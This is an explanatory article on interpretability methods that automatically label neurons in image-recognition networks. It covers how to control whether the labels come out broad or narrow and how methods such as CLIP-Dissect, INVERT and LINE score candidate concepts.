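# Controlling how specific or general automatic neuron labels are in vision models

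## How neurons get labels, and what the level of a label means

Neuron labelling automatically describes, in words, what individual neurons in an image-recognition network respond to. Such a network turns an image into numbers through a stack of layers, each containing hundreds or thousands of neurons. Training determines what each neuron responds to, so engineers have to observe the trained neuron to find out what it does. Labelling software automates this work and gives the neuron a short text label, such as "garbage truck", "truck" or "vehicle". These labels differ in their level of abstraction, or how general they are, and most labelling methods give users little control over that level.

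The meaning of "neuron" depends on the type of network. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a neuron is one channel of a layer. Its output for an image is a coarse grid of numbers, which are high where the filter matches the image. Methods that need a single number per image usually average the grid. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes information between them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels neurons in transformer layers that already give one number per neuron. In both types of network, the output is called the neuron's activation. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small and much-studied network, has 512 neurons, and that of the larger ResNet-50 has 2,048, so interpreting them by hand is slow.

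### From images to a label

Labelling methods mostly follow the same steps. The user picks a probing dataset, runs its images through the network and records the activations. The method then gathers evidence about one neuron, often just the images that activate it most, sometimes its activations on the whole dataset. It also needs candidate concepts, which are words or phrases that might serve as the label. The method scores each candidate by how well it matches the neuron's activations and outputs the one with the highest score.

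The classic version of this procedure is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). It merged five collections of annotated images into one probing dataset, Broden, in which people had outlined most of the concepts pixel by pixel. The candidate labels also came from Broden: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. For each neuron, the method finds the threshold that only 0.5% of all positions in its activation grids exceed. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold. In every image, this region can be compared with the one that an annotator marked as, for instance, a cat.

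The score for this comparison is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) ÷ (area where at least one of the two holds)

The method sums the intersection and union areas over the dataset before dividing. The resulting IoU ranges from 0, when the regions never overlap, to 1, when they coincide. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. If a neuron exceeded it for several concepts, they kept only the top-ranked one.

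This design included several implicit decisions about the level of labels. A black pixel on the left front leg of a cat carries three Broden labels, "cat", "leg" and "black", and a neuron active there received whichever label overlapped best with its activity across the dataset. Broden's compilers had also removed 29 words as too general, such as "machine" for "car", so no neuron could receive them. Some neurons had no exact match among the available words, such as one that Bau and colleagues noticed was active on both horses and dogs. When they asked human raters whether the labels fitted the most active image patches, the raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network, compared with 91% of descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures poorly matched what the neurons responded to, the figures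 were 37% and 82%.

Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that avoids this by using only labels for whether a concept applies to an image as a whole. INVERT scores each candidate concept by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Among all possible pairs of one image with the concept and one without it, AUC is the share in which the image with the concept has the higher activation. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every image with the concept has a higher activation than every image without it.

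Bykov and colleagues took their candidate labels from ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. The class names come from WordNet, a database of English words that links each narrower term to its broader ones, called hypernyms. For example, "truck" is a hypernym of "garbage truck", and "vehicle" is a hypernym of both. The team followed these links upwards and added 473 hypernyms to the 1,000 classes, so both broad and narrow terms were candidates for each neuron's label.

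More recent methods use other AI models for part of the labeling, so labels don't have to come from a fixed word list. In the 2026 pipeline LINE, a language model receives a list of the concepts already tried, with their scores, and proposes a new one. An image generator then produces five pictures of the new concept, and the neuron's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. One neuron was first labeled "pool table", but after ten rounds LINE found that it responded more strongly to "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues built LINE partly because fixed vocabularies often lack the right word, and partly because they found the descriptions produced by existing methods overly specific.

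### Formulas as labels

A label need not be a single word. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let the method join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, so that a neuron active on white cats and on dogs of any colour could get the label "(cat AND white) OR dog", to take the example that La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use. The number of possible formulas is far too large to try them all. Mu and Andreas therefore searched step by step: keep the ten best formulas so far, extend each with one more concept, score the results by IoU, keep the best ten again, and stop at a set length. (This is a beam search.)

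For the 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The overlap is still modest, but the longer labels corrected some misleading short ones. One neuron's best single-concept label was "bullring", but the neuron was a fairly general detector of sports grounds. Its ten-concept formula listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excluded football fields.

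### Three meanings of "more specific"

People who ask for a more specific label may want quite different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Someone who asks for a more specific label may want a narrower category. Every garbage truck is a truck and every truck is a vehicle, so moving from "vehicle" to "garbage truck" can only remove images from the set the label covers. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) defined a category's level of abstraction as its inclusiveness within a taxonomy. In experiments, they found that people first categorise what they see at a "basic" level in the middle, such as "truck" between "vehicle" and "pick-up truck".

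A user may also want a label that names a different kind of property, rather than a broader or narrower one. "Cat", "leg" and "black", for example, name a whole object, a part and a colour, so none is a narrower version of another. La Rosa and Gilpin use "granularity" to cover both these differences and differences of category. In a network that tells bird species apart, they labelled one neuron twice, once with concepts for whole birds (species, colours, shapes) and once with concepts for parts of birds. Both labels were informative, and neither was broader than the other. The neuron picked out birds of certain species and colours, and also particular parts of birds.

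The remaining possibility is a longer or more detailed phrase, which can be either broader or narrower than a short one. The sports-ground formula is ten times as long as "bullring" and far broader. Another label that Mu and Andreas found, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", is longer than "water or river" and narrower. Adding a concept with OR can only widen a label, while adding one with AND or AND NOT can only narrow it. In ordinary prose, too, "large vehicle of any kind, on or off the road" is longer than "garbage truck" and much broader.

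In what follows, level of abstraction means the breadth of the category.

### Level and faithfulness

A label's level is different from its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the neuron responds to. As an invented example, suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 images, and 100 of them activate a neuron, that is, push its activation above some threshold. Garbage trucks appear in 20 images, 18 of which activate the neuron. Trucks of any kind, including garbage trucks, appear in 100 images, 90 of which activate it. Vehicles of any kind, including trucks, appear in 300 images, 95 of which activate it. The IoU here counts whole images instead of pixels.

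| Label | Images it applies to | Of these, activating | Share of the 100 activating images it covers | Share of its own images that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 20 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Truck | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Vehicle | 300 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Of the 100 images that activate the neuron, 90 show trucks. Another 10 images show trucks but don't activate it, so the IoU for "truck" is 90/110. The label "garbage truck" predicts activation well, because 90% of garbage truck images activate the neuron, but it covers only 18 of the 100 activating images. "Vehicle" covers 95 of them, but two-thirds of vehicle images don't activate the neuron.

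The neuron activates for 72 of the 80 trucks that are not garbage trucks, or 90%, the same rate as for garbage trucks. It activates for only 5 of the 200 vehicles that are not trucks, or 2.5%. These differences between the rows suggest that "truck" is the right level for the neuron's label, at least judging by these images, because the neuron responds equally often to both groups of trucks and rarely to other vehicles. A different neuron might respond only to garbage trucks, in which case "truck" would be too broad a label even if it seemed the natural word to use.

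Each measure also has its own bias. The share of activating images covered can never fall when a label gets broader, so "vehicle" must score at least as high as "truck" in that column. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing a label with the top-activating images alone, a common practice, measures only this kind of coverage. If the activations in the example are treated as simply on or off and ties count as half, AUC is 0.91 for "garbage truck", 0.94 for "truck" and 0.65 for "vehicle". "Garbage truck" scores far below "truck" on IoU but almost matches it on AUC, because the 82 activating images it misses are a small part of the 980 images without a garbage truck.

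Real neurons seldom have edges as clean as this. Bykov and colleagues give three labels for one neuron of a ResNet-18, which they obtained by raising the minimum concept fraction, the share of images in the probing dataset to which a label must apply:

- "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" applies to 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96;
- a label for recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups applies to 0.7% and reaches 0.92;
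- a label for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars applies to 1.6% and reaches 0.82.

All three labels do far better than chance. The middle label does only slightly worse than the narrowest, and a user with a reason to prefer the broader wording could defend choosing it. The drop from the middle label to the broadest is more than twice as large.

Some neurons have no single correct level of label. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that "airplane" and "airport" can count as two concepts or as one broader concept, "aviation", so whether a neuron responds to one thing or several depends on the words used. For other neurons, no broader word helps. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 that did make sense, 28 had a common visual theme that the words in the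 formula did not name. For example, the neuron labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails. A broader word for those three nouns, such as "artefact", would apply to nearly every photograph of a street and would not describe the rails.

### Who wants which level

When several labels fit a neuron reasonably well, the choice between them depends on the task. An auditor summarising a whole layer needs labels broad enough for several neurons to share. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes such a summary, which groups the neurons of a ResNet-50 into parent categories. The largest category, "dog", contains more than 146 of 2,048 neurons. Detailed labels would not group neurons this way. When Mu and Andreas labelled 512 neurons with formulas of up to ten concepts, no two neurons had the same label.

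Broad labels can also be accurate but unhelpful. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate labels for the network that distinguishes bird species, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared their own labels with labels from a fixed vocabulary of everyday objects, which includes "bird" but no species. The everyday labels scored higher on whether the concepts appeared in the active regions (3.83 against 3.32), but much lower on whether the concepts helped with the task (2.59 against 4.30). Every image in that dataset shows a bird, so the label "bird" cannot help distinguish species.

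Specialists tend to prefer specific labels, in computing and elsewhere. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, found that bird and dog experts used names such as "robin" as often as "bird" in their own field. Someone looking for a faulty cue in a network may need a specific label to find it. One neuron in the scene-recognition network contributed strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". "Water" would have been a sensible label, but the longer formula showed that the neuron responded to water that is not blue. When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network's prediction changed to "grotto".

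## Finding out why a label came out too narrow or too broad

A label that is too narrow or too broad usually results from a choice the software's developers made in advance: which images count as evidence, whether to crop them, where candidate concepts come from, how to score those concepts, or how many labels to print. CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect differ greatly in these choices, so comparing the two methods shows how the choices affect a label's specificity.

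### Two methods, step by step

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) labels neurons using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into vectors called embeddings, placing an image close to a text that describes it. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the user supplies a probing dataset of images and a list of words. CLIP scores how well each image matches each word. The method then compares each word's scores with the neuron's activations on the same images, and the word with the closest match becomes the label. Nobody has to annotate the images, but the label can only be as narrow or as broad as the words on the list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.

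Bai and colleagues designed Describe-and-Dissect to work without a list:

1. The software cuts out the regions of the top-activating images where the neuron is most active and adds these crops to the probing dataset. It then picks the top-activating images again, from originals and crops together.
2. A captioning model describes each of these images. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, strips unnecessary detail from the captions and writes five candidate labels for what they have in common.
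3. An image generator draws ten pictures of each candidate, and the software ranks all fifty by how strongly they activate the neuron.

The method squares the ranks of each candidate's five best pictures, averages the squares and orders the candidates by the result. The first-ranked candidate gets a factor of 4, the next 3, and so on down to 0. The method then multiplies this factor by the CLIP similarity between the candidate's pictures and the neuron's top-activating images, and picks the candidate with the highest product. The second-ranked candidate is therefore chosen only if its similarity is more than a third higher than the first's.

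The second and third steps have opposite effects on how specific a label is. Summarising makes labels broader. When Bai and colleagues removed the language model, one neuron got the label "pile of oranges", which fitted a single image and missed the orange colour that the images shared. Choosing with generated pictures can make labels narrower again. Adding that step changed another neuron's label from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". Human raters slightly preferred the full method, giving it 3.97 out of 5 against 3.84, though there was no difference in the network's first layer.

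### The images

Top-activating images often share features besides the one the neuron responds to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units. These units can be labelled like neurons. Nearly all the top images for one unit contained a spider, and several methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". But the fifth-strongest image showed a web with no spider. Generated pictures of spiders didn't activate the unit strongly, while pictures of spider webs did.

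These images also show only a neuron's strongest responses. If a neuron responds strongly to garbage trucks and moderately to all other trucks, its top thirty images may all be garbage trucks, and nothing in them would suggest the label "truck".

There is poor evidence that using more images fixes the problem. Bouanani and colleagues varied the number of images from 10 to 100 and measured how strongly each neuron responded to generated pictures of its label, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing dataset. On a ResNet-50, the figure fell from 32.2% to 29.6% for CLIP-Dissect, and from 29.2% to 24.2% for SemanticLens, which averages the embeddings of the top images and picks the closest text. Labels score higher on this measure when they produce strong responses, so covering moderate responses as well would not raise a label's score.

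Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to a neuron's full range of activations, scored higher than CLIP-Dissect on a measure that also covers the full range. This measure is the correlation, across new photographs, between the neuron's activation and how well each photograph matches the label. It averaged 0.28 for Linear Explanations and 0.24 for CLIP-Dissect. Bouanani and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations has an advantage because its training resembles this test.

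### Cropping

Zaigrajew and colleagues blame cropping for labels that are too broad. In their view, crops are often hard to interpret, so the captioning model falls back on vague descriptions, such as "various perched creatures". They cite the low scores of Describe-and-Dissect in their tests, where its AUC averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.95 for their own method, LINE. (This AUC compares generated pictures of the label with ordinary photographs.)

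The numbers are weaker support than they look, partly because the methods differ in other ways besides cropping, so comparing them can't show what cropping does. A bug in the cropping code also affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformers, where it averaged 0.63. On the four convolutional networks it averaged 0.83, close to the 0.84 of INVERT, which doesn't crop. On the two networks trained to recognise scenes, Describe-and-Dissect also had the highest correlation with activations across the whole dataset, ahead of LINE, although all the correlations were below 0.1.

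Bai and colleagues warn that crops alone can produce vague labels. For one neuron, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". Their method therefore keeps both crops and whole images. They argue that cropping removes irrelevant background, but this claim also rests on a few examples. To check whether cropping helps, users can run the method on the same neurons with and without crops and compare the labels.

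Bai and colleagues had people rate the labels from the complete Describe-and-Dissect method. On a ResNet-50, raters gave its labels 4.15 out of 5 and CLIP-Dissect's labels 3.67. But they saw only each neuron's ten top-activating images, so their ratings measure how well a label covers those images and can't rule out that it is too broad.

### The candidates

A method that picks labels from a fixed word list can't choose a word at the right level of specificity if the list doesn't contain one. LINE labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, while CLIP-Dissect labelled it "juvenile". CLIP-Dissect's list of the 20,000 most common English words probably doesn't include "ptarmigan", but it surely includes "bird", so the list can't fully explain why the method chose "juvenile".

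Bouanani and colleagues provide better evidence that lists matter. They started with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and added labels that a vision-language model proposed after seeing the top images. CLIP-Dissect then chose one of the new labels for 52 of 200 neurons in a ResNet-50. The average response to generated pictures of the label rose from 31.1% to 36.4% of the maximum. In tests of LINE, the winning label came from outside the starting list for a quarter of neurons.

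When a method writes its own candidate labels instead of taking them from a list, the prompt can make the label too narrow or too broad. Describe-and-Dissect prompts for one to five words that cover "most, not necessarily all" of the similarities between captions. Bouanani and colleagues asked their model for concepts shared by all the images. If eight images show garbage trucks and a ninth shows a pickup, the first prompt allows "garbage truck", while the second requires "truck" or something broader.

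The examples in the prompt may also influence the labels. One of the two example answers that Bai and colleagues gave GPT was "red-themed scenes", and their method later produced "blue-themed scenes" and "green-themed imagery". Those labels may be accurate, since many neurons in early layers respond to colour, but a user who keeps seeing the same phrasing should try different examples.

### The score and the output

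A score based on average activation favours narrow labels because the average for a category is a weighted average of the averages for its subcategories, so at least one subcategory always scores at least as high. Suppose garbage trucks activate a neuron at 5.0 on average and all other trucks at 4.5. "Truck" then scores between the two, and "garbage truck" scores higher even though the neuron responds to every kind of truck.

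LINE uses this kind of score, and one of the ResNet-18 neurons it labeled shows the effect. Generated pictures of a great grey owl activated the neuron at 4.79 on average, compared with 4.29 for a bald eagle and 3.13 for a "bird of prey". LINE labeled the neuron "great grey owl". But the average activation for the eagle pictures was higher than the activation for 99% of the photographs in the dataset, so the label leaves out an important part of what the neuron responds to. INVERT, which selects labels by AUC, labeled the same neuron "bird of prey". When Zaigrajew and colleagues tested both labels on generated pictures, each had an AUC of 0.99.

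AUC is more tolerant of broad labels, but here it can't distinguish the two levels. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose average activation partly because AUC often reaches its maximum. They acknowledge that the benchmark they used may favour specific concepts.

Printing only the top-scoring label hides how close the other candidates came. For the neuron labelled "ptarmigan", the second-best candidate was "bird", with a score of 2.80 against 2.91. Many users would accept the slightly lower score to get a broader word, but they can only make that choice if they see both scores. LINE keeps the scores of every candidate it tried. Bai and colleagues describe a version of their method that prints several labels and drops any that are too similar to one already chosen. This filter suits neurons that respond to unrelated things, but it could also remove the broader or narrower versions of a label that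 someone adjusting its specificity needs.

### Are labels usually too specific or too broad?

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that existing methods often produce overly specific descriptions, while Bouanani and colleagues write that relying on top-activating images often produces overly broad ones.

The first complaint is mainly about methods that generate text, and Zaigrajew and colleagues give MILAN, a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of neurons, as the example. Their main comparison doesn't include MILAN, so it can't confirm the complaint. Bai and colleagues did test MILAN. They used labels to find neurons that could recognise categories absent from the network's training, and the neurons chosen with MILAN's labels did worse (AUC of 0.59 to 0.65) than those chosen with Describe-and-Dissect's (0.70 to 0.74). They suspected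 the opposite problem, that MILAN's descriptions were too generic.

In the examples they discuss, Zaigrajew and colleagues sometimes prefer a narrower label (LINE's "hen" over "chicken") and sometimes a broader one (LINE's "aquatic biome" over "snorkeling"). Their main results don't measure how broad the labels are. The claim that existing labels are too specific is plausible, given how scoring works, but it rests on examples, and LINE's own score has the same bias.

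Bouanani and colleagues have more data, though much of it isn't about breadth. They asked vision-language models for three labels for each of 200 sparse autoencoder units, first using only the top images and then adding contrastive images, which look similar but activate the unit weakly. Adding these images raised the average label length from 10.7 to 13.1 characters and the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. For all but one of the models, the labels also matched the units' activations significantly better.

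Longer labels aren't necessarily narrower, as the formulas in the previous section showed. The number of distinct labels is more informative, because broad words tend to recur, but it also counts synonyms as distinct. The better match with activations is good evidence that the labels became more faithful, though it doesn't show that the original labels were too broad.

Their best-known examples involve labels that name the wrong object. In one, a neuron that responds to cartons gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. The label is too broad because it applies to cats on sofas, which don't activate the neuron, and too narrow because it misses cartons without cats. Moving up or down WordNet from "cat" wouldn't reach "carton", because "cat" isn't a broader or narrower word for "carton".

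The two complaints are compatible because they concern different problems. Bouanani and colleagues mostly describe a problem with the evidence, where the top images share incidental content and the label describes that content. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe labels that capture one strong example of what a neuron responds to but miss the wider category, which can happen even when the evidence is sound. A user should check that the label names the right thing before adjusting how specific it is.

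| Symptom | Likely cause | How to confirm it | Setting to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label names something that often appears beside the real object ("spider" for a web) | The top images share incidental content | Test images of each object without the other | Add contrastive images |
| The label is too narrow, and related categories also activate the neuron ("great grey owl") | The score rewards the strongest response, or the top images show only one kind | Measure activation on sibling categories, such as eagles and hawks | Use a score that counts coverage, such as IoU, and images from the whole activation range |
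| The label is vague ("various perched creatures") | The captioning model can't interpret the crops, or the neuron responds to several unrelated things | Rerun without crops, then sort the top images into groups by hand | Turn cropping off or keep whole images too; allow several labels |
| The label is in the right area, but a better word exists | The word list lacks that word | Search the list, add the word and rerun | Extend or replace the list |
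| Many labels share the same phrasing ("blue-themed", "green-themed") | The prompt's examples or length limit shape the wording | Rerun a few neurons with different examples | Rewrite the prompt, stating the level wanted |
| A broader or narrower label would have served better and scored almost as well ("bird" for "ptarmigan") | The software prints only the winner | Print the top candidates with their scores | Choose among near-ties by level |

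## Choosing the candidate concepts

If none of the candidate concepts is at the right level of generality, the user has to supply better ones. These can come from a taxonomy, which already arranges concepts from narrow to broad, or from a list written for the task. Some methods also require annotations of which images, or which parts of them, show each concept, so a person or a model has to add these annotations before the method can use a new concept.

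### Spreading annotations upwards

Annotators usually give an object one name, so someone who outlines a cat labels it "cat" but not "mammal" or "animal". A method that compares neurons with these outlines therefore can't consider "animal". A taxonomy can add the broader concepts. Because every cat is an animal, every region marked "cat" can also count as "animal", and so can every region marked "dog" or "horse". The region for a broad concept is the union of the regions for all the narrower concepts below it in the taxonomy.

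INVERT similarly adds hypernyms to its candidates, using labels for whole images. La Rosa and Gilpin credit Massidda and Bacciu with extending Mu and Andreas's formula labels, which need outlines, in this way. Their *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu, 2023) used an ontology, a formal map of how concepts relate, to infer broader annotations from narrower ones.

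An invented example shows the effect. A neuron is active over 100 units of image area, 15 of which show no animal.

| Candidate | Area it covers | Active area inside it | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50 | 40 | 0.36 |
| Dog | 40 | 30 | 0.27 |
| Horse | 20 | 15 | 0.14 |
| Animal (inferred) | 110 | 85 | 0.68 |

Without the last row, the neuron would get the label "cat", which misses more than half of its active area. But the broader label doesn't always score higher. If the neuron were active over only 50 units, 40 of them on cats and 2 on other animals, "cat" would score 0.67 and "animal" 0.36. The formula "cat OR dog OR horse" marks the same region as "animal" here, but it takes up three places in a formula of limited length.

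A taxonomy can extend annotations only to more general concepts. A region marked "bird" can also be labeled "animal", but the taxonomy doesn't show which species the region contains. A user who wants narrower labels than the annotators provided needs new annotations. The inferred "animal" regions also omit any animal the annotators left unmarked.

### Starting from the concept

Most labelling methods start with a neuron and look for a concept that fits it. Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, instead started with a concept from any level of WordNet and looked for the neurons responsible for it. They studied convolutional networks trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The training labels included "husky" and "Persian cat", but not "mammal" or "animal".

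HINT works in three steps:

1. For each image of a concept, the software calculates how strongly each position in a layer's activation grids influences the network's output for that concept. It rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. Positions at 0.5 or above become the concept's regions, and the rest become background.
2. For each concept, it trains a simple classifier on the neurons' activations. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations at one position and turns it into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the position belongs to the concept, rather than to another concept or the background.
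3. It scores each neuron's contribution to each classifier with a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player adds to a team. The software keeps a random selection of the other neurons intact, scrambles the rest, and records how much the classifier's output changes when the neuron under study stays intact too. It repeats this with many selections and averages the changes.

The Shapley value gives credit to a neuron that is useless alone but helpful when combined with others. The result is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each concept. To label a neuron, a reader can look along its row to see which concepts it contributes to, from broad to narrow.

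In a late convolutional layer of VGG-19, an older network, neuron 445 contributed more than any other neuron to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". Wang and colleagues conclude that the neuron captures both general features and ones specific to a group of species, although nobody had labelled either in the training data. They also found that the broad concepts emerge late in the network. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier for "mammal" had an F1 score of 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in neuron 445's layer.

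The scores in the row for neuron 445 are not enough to choose its label. A neuron that responded only to dogs would help to detect canines. It would also help to detect carnivores, mammals, vertebrates and animals, because dogs make up a large share of ImageNet's mammals. All five scores could therefore be high for a neuron whose best label is "canine". To find the right label, a user would have to measure neuron 445's activation on mammals that are not canines, and then on animals that are not mammals.

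The scores also need careful interpretation because the formula uses the size of each neuron's effect on the classifier but not its sign, so a neuron that stops activating when a bird appears can score as highly for "bird" as one that responds to birds. Some neurons also contributed to concepts that share no hypernym useful as a label. Neuron 199, for example, had high scores for both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier marked the wheels in pictures of cars.

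The top concept in the hierarchy that Wang and colleagues used is "whole", a WordNet category that includes animals, people and plants. Its classifier tended to mark entire objects, while classifiers for narrower concepts marked distinctive details such as eyes and heads. They explain that the regions for "whole" contain the features of all its subcategories, which is another form of the upward spreading of annotations. This made "whole" useful for finding an object's outline, but as a neuron label it would give almost no information.

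Wang and colleagues checked the links between neurons and concepts by using the classifiers to locate objects. They trained the "animal" classifier on only the highest-scoring neurons of a layer and had it draw a box around the bird in each photograph. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeded 0.5. With the top 10% of neurons, a ResNet-50 located 60.2% of the birds, and with the top 80% it located 80.2%. A VGG-16 located 66.6% with the top 10%, and adding neurons didn't improve on that. Wang and colleagues infer that few neurons in the VGG-16 are responsible for "animal", while most neurons in the ResNet-50 contribute to it. This supports the scores for groups of neurons, but the scores are less useful for labelling single neurons if most of a layer contributes to "animal", because that label would hardly distinguish one neuron from another.

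### Reasoning over two million classes

Concept induction combines a taxonomy with logical reasoning. Given positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, the software searches for a description that fits all the positives and none of the negatives. If the positive images show sofas, stools and armchairs, for example, and the taxonomy places all three under "seat", that word can describe the whole set even if no annotator used it.

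Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, applied this to a variant of ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and streets. They labelled the 64 neurons of a layer near the output. Their background knowledge was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, a hundred times the number of words on CLIP-Dissect's usual list. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators had named and outlined the objects. The software used only the names, matching each to the Wikipedia class with the same spelling.

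For each neuron, images that reached at least 80% of its highest activation formed the positive set, and images that stayed at or below 20% formed the negative set. The search program then ranked possible descriptions by their coverage:

coverage = (positive images that the description fits + negative images that it doesn't fit) ÷ (all positive and negative images)

The top-ranked description became the neuron's provisional label. Some of these labels join two terms, such as "mountain, bushes", and apply only to images that show both.

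To test the labels, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each one and ran the results through the network. They accepted a label if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, however often other images did so too. The label "crosswalk" for neuron 1 passed with 89%, while 29% of the images for other labels also activated that neuron. They held back a fifth of the images to test whether each accepted label's images activated the neuron more strongly than the rest. (They also estimated error margins for labels, as a further check.)

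Dalal and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on the same network. They also gave GPT-4 the object names from the positive images and from a few negative ones, and asked how the two groups differed. Fifty of the 64 neurons responded to at least one image. Concept induction produced accepted labels for 20 neurons, CLIP-Dissect for 8 and GPT-4 for 27. On held-out images, 19, 8 and 25 of these labels passed, respectively. Without repeats, 18 labels remain from concept induction, 5 from CLIP-Dissect and 14 from GPT-4.

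Dalal and colleagues attribute the greater variety to the rich background knowledge. But the three methods also tended to produce different kinds of label. The first percentage in the table is the share of the label's own images that activated the neuron, and the second is the share of images for the method's other labels that activated it.

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
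| 1 | Crosswalk (89%, 29%) | Restaurants (32%, 34%) | Street scene (92%, 30%) |
| 3 | Night table (90%, 57%) | Dresser (95%, 66%) | Bedroom (98%, 63%) |
| 8 | Shower stall and cistern (100%, 53%) | Restaurants (24%, 38%) | Bathroom (99%, 48%) |
| 48 | Road (100%, 74%) | Bedroom (9%, 60%) | Urban street scene (99%, 55%) |

Concept induction named objects, such as "night table", while GPT-4 mostly named the scenes that contain them, such as "bedroom". A night table isn't a kind of bedroom, so neither label is a broader version of the other. Both passed the test, so its results can't help a user choose between them. GPT-4's labels often repeat the categories the network was trained to output, so "night table" is more informative for someone who wants to know which cues the network uses to recognise a bedroom. GPT-4 may have mostly named scenes because it was prompted for "classes of objects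 or general scenario".

Nearly all the winning labels named specific objects, such as "soap dispenser", "fire hydrant" and "left arm". Hardly any were broad categories such as "furniture", even though the two million candidate classes included the upper levels of the hierarchy. The coverage formula probably explains this. Dalal and colleagues mention that the positive sets were smaller than the negative ones. When negatives far outnumber positives, a broad description can lose more coverage by fitting negative images than it gains by fitting the positives. Suppose a neuron has 20 positive and 980 negative images. A description that fits no image has a coverage of 980/1,000, or 0.98, while a broad one that fits all 20 positives and 50 negatives scores only 0.95.

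In the published scores, all 50 top descriptions had a coverage of at least 0.96, so coverage hardly distinguished good labels from bad ones. "Paper towels, jar" scored 0.999 for one neuron, but none of the images Google returned for it activated that neuron. A user who wants broader labels from concept induction could weight the two sets equally, or use IoU, before looking for a larger taxonomy.

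Readers may also prefer words other than those the taxonomy tends to supply. In a separate experiment, Dalal and colleagues asked people to choose between descriptions of what distinguished one set of photographs from another. People chose GPT-4's descriptions over those from concept induction 63% of the time, and human-written descriptions over those from concept induction 83% of the time. When prompting GPT-4 for this task, the researchers had aimed for concepts from the middle of the hierarchy. The experiment tested only how well the wording suits readers, because it didn't involve neurons.

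### Lists written by the user

La Rosa and Gilpin let the user write the candidates, at any level, and use a model to find them in the images. An open-vocabulary segmentation model divides an image into regions and gives each region a name from whatever list it receives, including names that were not in its training data. This removes the need for human outlines, and it works towards narrower concepts as well as broader ones. The procedure has four steps:

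1. The user writes the concepts and sorts them into separate sets, one for each level or kind of property. No name may appear in two sets.
2. The segmentation model processes every image once for each set and assigns each pixel to one concept from that set. The same pixel can therefore be "black-footed albatross" in the set of species and "bird's wing" in the set of parts.
3. The software searches for the formula with the highest IoU, using a beam search like that of Mu and Andreas. It keeps the five best formulas at each stage and allows up to three concepts in a formula. The user can restrict the search to one set, which fixes the level or kind of property, or open it to all sets, in which case the best-fitting level wins.
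4. The user compares the label with the images, adds or removes concepts, and runs the software again. The segmentation model only has to repeat its work for the sets that changed.

Keeping the levels in separate sets matters because the segmentation model must choose one concept per pixel. If "animal" and "cat" are in the same set, the model can label a cat as either, depending on its training. The "animal" region may then leave out the cats, which would make comparing "animal" with "cat" as neuron labels misleading. With separate sets, both labels can cover the cat.

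To revise a list, the user looks at places where the neuron is active but the formula doesn't apply. One neuron in a scene-recognition network had a label that consisted of near-synonyms for "trade name" and had an IoU of 0.093. The pictures seemed to show shops and shop windows, which were not on the list. After La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts, the new label included them and had a higher IoU.

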